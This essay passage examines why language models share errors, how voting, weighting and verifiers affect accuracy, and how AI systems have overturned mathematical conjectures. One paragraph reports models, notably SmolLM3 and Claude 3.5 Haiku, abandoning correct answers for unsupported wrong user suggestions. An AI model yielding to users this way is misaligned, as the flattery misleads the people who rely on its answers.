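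Other studies are less favourable to voting, partly because they compare it with the best single model instead of one model's repeated answers. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) reanalysed seven older models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.285. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the seven were equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. Their vote was right on 88.6% of questions, below the best model's 95.3%, although on 99.8% of questions at least one model was right. Giving reliable models more weight raised the vote's accuracy to 96.2%, but this requires questions with known answers to measure each model's reliability.

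Weighting also helped in forecasting, where the training data can't contain the answer if the event happens after training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 models for questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. A weighted combination was more accurate than any single model. The models were still much less accurate than the market, even when Douven compared them with market prices from the time their training data ended.

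### Possible causes of shared errors

Shared training text is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, since most developers start from Common Crawl and apply similar filters. Training text has also been shown to cause some errors. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the truth, and the Llama experiment shows that scripted news can shift political answers. Neither result shows how much of the 60% agreement in exam errors comes from shared text.

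Kim and colleagues also found that, among the 349 models on the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and having the same basic architecture raised it by 7.6 points. The effect of architecture is hard to separate from that of training text here, because many open models are adapted from the same pretrained model and so share both its design and its corpus.

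Some models are also trained on one another's output. Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, both missed the same 22% or so of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Training on the same websites could hardly produce such a close match, so a common base model or some other direct link seems far more likely.

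To separate the effects of training data from those of model design, researchers would have to train models of the same design on different corpora, and models of different designs on the same corpus, then compare their errors. All the studies of shared error described above used finished models, so they can measure how much the errors overlap but provide little evidence about what caused the overlap.

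### When the evidence is against the majority

In TruthfulQA, popular belief is wrong but careful sources agree on the answer. A model faces a harder problem when experts have recently changed their minds, because most of the text still supports the old view. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested this with questions drawn from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The medical consensus had changed on 512 of the questions, and all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. The change could have come after the training data ended, in which case newer data would fix the problem. The newer finding could also have been in the data but outnumbered, and then more data of the same kind might not help.

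Retracted papers raise a similar difficulty. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 articles, 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, and about two thirds of the answers were positive. A retraction does not make every claim in a paper false, and this was a small model without live search. Still, the result is what one would expect from a model trained on a literature in which few later citations mention that a finding has failed.

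A model may do better when its prompt includes the evidence. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that when a prompt contained only a coherent text contradicting what a model had learned, the model usually accepted the text. When the prompt contained texts on both sides, models tended to favour what they had already learned and whichever side had more texts. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models relied heavily on how closely a web page matched the question and largely ignored whether it cited scientific work. These results suggest that ten pages repeating a claim could outweigh one page that tests it. Both studies are old by the standards of the field, however, and newer models may weigh evidence better.

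A model that yields to every correction has not learned to follow evidence either. Nee and colleagues measured how ten models responded when a user suggested a different answer without giving a reason. GPT-4o gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 8.3% of the time and accepted a right suggestion 79.9% of the time, so it often distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted nearly every right suggestion but also 47.6% of the wrong ones. SmolLM3, a small open model, adopted every suggestion, right or wrong.

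## Results that went beyond or against the human sources

The chess model could beat the players it learned from because different players blundered in different positions. Correcting an error that all the sources share requires outside evidence, which a verifier can supply in some fields.

### How a checker overrules the majority

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Sixty attempts give 87 × 93, which equals 8,091. Another 35 give various other wrong pairs, and five give 83 × 97, which is correct. A majority vote would select 87 × 93, and a low temperature would make the model give that answer almost every time. A program that multiplies each pair keeps only the five correct attempts. This check doesn't require the answer in advance or depend on how many attempts agree.

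Training then makes attempts like those five more likely. A common method gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the group's average, here 0.05, so a correct attempt scores +0.95 and a wrong one −0.05. It then raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers that of the others. Unlike pretraining, which teaches a model to predict what a person wrote next, this method reinforces any attempt that passes the check, although people usually still write the problem and the checker.

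The method needs some successes to start from. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 99.4% when *p* is 5%, but only about 1% when *p* is 0.01%. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining on human text is valuable partly because it raises *p* enough for the method to work.

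*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it to imitate example answers. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### Go without human games

The board game Go has a nearly perfect verifier, because the rules determine who has won. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind used this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They gave their program, AlphaGo Zero, the rules but no human games, and it began by playing at random.

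Before each move, AlphaGo Zero explored possible continuations 1,600 times, guided by a neural network. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

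The researchers also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero shows that training entirely on generated data does not always cause collapse. The rules of Go determined the correct result of every game, whereas the chains of language models had no such correction.

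David Silver and Richard Sutton generalised from such cases in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that developers will soon have used up most high-quality human data and that human data cannot contain discoveries people have yet to make. They also objected to rewards from raters who judge a plan by reading it, because raters cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise. They wanted systems to act in the world and learn from the measured results. Their example from mathematics was AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

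Go and formal proof provide exact, fast feedback, so results in them are weak evidence about areas without it. Silver and Sutton suggested that a health assistant could learn from measurements such as heart rate and sleep, but a drug can lower someone's heart rate while making them more ill. Their proposal to let users' feedback adjust what the system is rewarded for is sensible, but it makes the check depend partly on human judgement again.

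### Hard problems that turned out to be easier

Computer scientists often cannot prove that a problem is hard, so they assume it is and build on that assumption. One such problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −9, 2, 4, 7, for example, −9 + 2 + 7 = 0. The standard method takes about n² steps for *n* numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. Another, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map. The standard method takes about n³ steps for *n* places. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents, even slightly.

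Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that gives the reasons for believing this. The main one was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. Such failures are weaker evidence if the researchers tried similar techniques.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 respectively. Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. An employee had asked an internal version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard, but the model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem in a 16-million-token session with no human input. The two researchers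 simplified and extended the result, and Claude then verified the main theorems with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Earlier fast methods computed the whole product, but this one breaks the task into smaller and smaller multiplications and skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this task, to argue that the task must be hard. Once the task had a fast algorithm, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

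For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm has enormous overhead that the exponent doesn't reflect. Its importance is mainly theoretical. Many related problems now have faster algorithms too, and the main reason for thinking others are hard no longer holds.

Later that month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm, which also has a Lean proof, has a running time that grows more slowly than any fixed exponential rate.

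### Long multiplication and the best possible speed

Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians believed for millennia that the multiplication method taught in schools was the fastest. That method takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits. A 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method for multiplying two n-digit numbers would take about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast in 2019. Harvey's university in Sydney said that this confirmed the conjecture (UNSW, 2019), but CNRS, the French research organisation where van der Hoeven worked, said that it still had to be proved that no faster method exists.

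In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying integers. It takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², too small for the saving to be detectable on any computer. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still considers the theoretical gap huge compared with earlier advances. Harvey notes that most of OpenAI's other new results "were at least supposed to be true", whereas this one contradicted what experts believed.

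Experts had also been too optimistic about some problems. For decades, many expected that two *n* × *n* tables of numbers could be multiplied in little more than *n*² steps, about the time it takes to write them down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 result that puts the lowest possible exponent of *n* at 9/4.

### Going beyond what people knew

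Other results settled questions on which there was no consensus. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, getting from one corner to the opposite one takes three edges, which equals its six faces minus its three dimensions. Warren Hirsch asked whether that many edges is always enough to get between any two corners of such a shape, and Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Under the polynomial version, the number of edges needed only has to stay below some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, because the method in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along edges.

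In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026; not the Kalai of the hallucination theorem) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. OpenAI disproved it in November 2026 with a proof verified in Lean. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports that researchers had been divided on the conjecture and that most would not have bet either way. Huiberts believed the result without reading the proof because it had a Lean certificate.

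A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture held that a function built from polynomials, taking several numbers and returning as many, can be reversed if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes an AI-found counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post. The function takes three numbers and has a constant factor of −2, but it sends several inputs to the same output, so it cannot be reversed. Checking this takes routine algebra, although mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a function.

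These cases show that a model's conclusions can go beyond the beliefs in its sources, and sometimes against them. They do not show that mathematical consensus is usually wrong, since they attracted attention because they were surprising. The same November release that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture also proved another long-standing conjecture, the sunflower conjecture, according to Gil Kalai.

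### What the proofs took from people

The usual reply is that pretraining still supplied the concepts. The 3SUM proof supports this well, because it uses a multiplication identity that Schönhage published in 1981, an algorithm by Don Coppersmith from 1982, and decades of work on converting one problem into another. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. OpenAI's multiplication algorithm also builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's.

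The literature therefore contained both the belief that 3SUM was hard and most of the tools needed to refute it. A model asked for the accepted view would have repeated the belief, but one that combined the tools correctly could refute it, however many papers assumed it was true. Human writing can thus provide useful methods even when its conclusions are unreliable.

The proof cannot show how much of the model's skill came from human text and how much from training on checked answers. The paper describes the session that produced the algorithm but not how Anthropic trained the model.

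### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which would take a leading expert a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and programming tools, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When the experts who had set those problems checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model's answers turned out to be right.

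A model trained to imitate the experts' original solutions would have learned those errors. But the check probably missed some errors. The experts re-examined the solutions that disagreed with the model's, so if an expert and the model had made the same mistake, their answer would have counted as correct. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

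Wrong answer keys are a wider problem in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers on leading tests and found that some evaluations were broken.

The human literature remained important in the test by Chandra and colleagues. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, even though many required formulas from specialised papers. The researchers concluded that the leading models had memorised much of the literature. They noted that AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a worthwhile question. In their experience, models were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck.

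### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or only draws out those it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They varied the number of attempts models had at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained on checked answers did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each model had 128 attempts per problem.

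For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 problems and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model is far more useful, solving about 54 problems while the original solves about four. With 256 attempts, the original solves all 80 and the trained model only 60, so training has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

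A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems, however many attempts they had. But another language model judged the reasoning, and it could have made the same errors as the models it was judging.

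Other critics argued that Yue and colleagues had studied models that had been trained too little. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt. It improved most on the tasks the original had done worst on. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

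*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits both results. The researchers taught a model a set of invented text operations, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model also became better at longer sequences, which it had not practised. Training on worked examples of the same combinations did not have this effect. In practice, the rewards gave the model a new ability to chain operations it already knew.

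Greater reliability alone can also let a model solve new problems. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The weaker model arguably already had the ability, but 256 attempts would be very unlikely to show it. The experiments by Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence that short training runs can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that human text permanently limits what models can do.

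### Where checks are slow or missing

Fields differ greatly in how quickly and cheaply a model can find out that it is wrong:

| Question | Available check | Time needed | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A proof checker | Usually seconds to hours | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Does this program work? | Running tests | Usually seconds to minutes | Whether the tests cover the important cases |
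| Does this drug prevent deaths? | A clinical trial | Often years | Whether the benefits justify the side effects |
| What did two ministers agree in private? | Letters, diaries and witnesses | No fixed time | Which of them to believe |
| Is it wrong to break this promise? | No independent check | None | The answer itself |

Even the strongest check still needs some human review. Harvey wanted a Lean proof of the multiplication result, but only if an expert checked its definitions and main statement, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

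A clinical trial can overturn medical consensus, as a proof can overturn a conjecture, but it needs far too many patients to serve as an ordinary training reward. Suppose a new drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing a hundred of a model's proposals would take hundreds of thousands of patients. Laboratory measurements are faster, but a drug can improve a measurement without helping patients.

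In history, physical evidence can settle some questions, such as the age of a parchment. Many others depend on testimony, and more attempts at an answer can't recover testimony that was never recorded. In ethics, a developer can reward answers that raters approve of, but this teaches the model the raters' views.

Verifiers could still help in such fields if the skills models learn by training with them carry over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. But in a controlled comparison of training methods using only mathematics problems, a model rewarded for correct answers kept or improved its abilities in other subjects, while one trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them. Careful reasoning may therefore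 transfer, for example by helping a model notice that two dates in a biography conflict.

Improvement in mathematics and programming is less likely to carry over to knowledge of facts. OpenAI reported in an April 2025 system card that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1, although o3 was better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct ones as well as more false ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.
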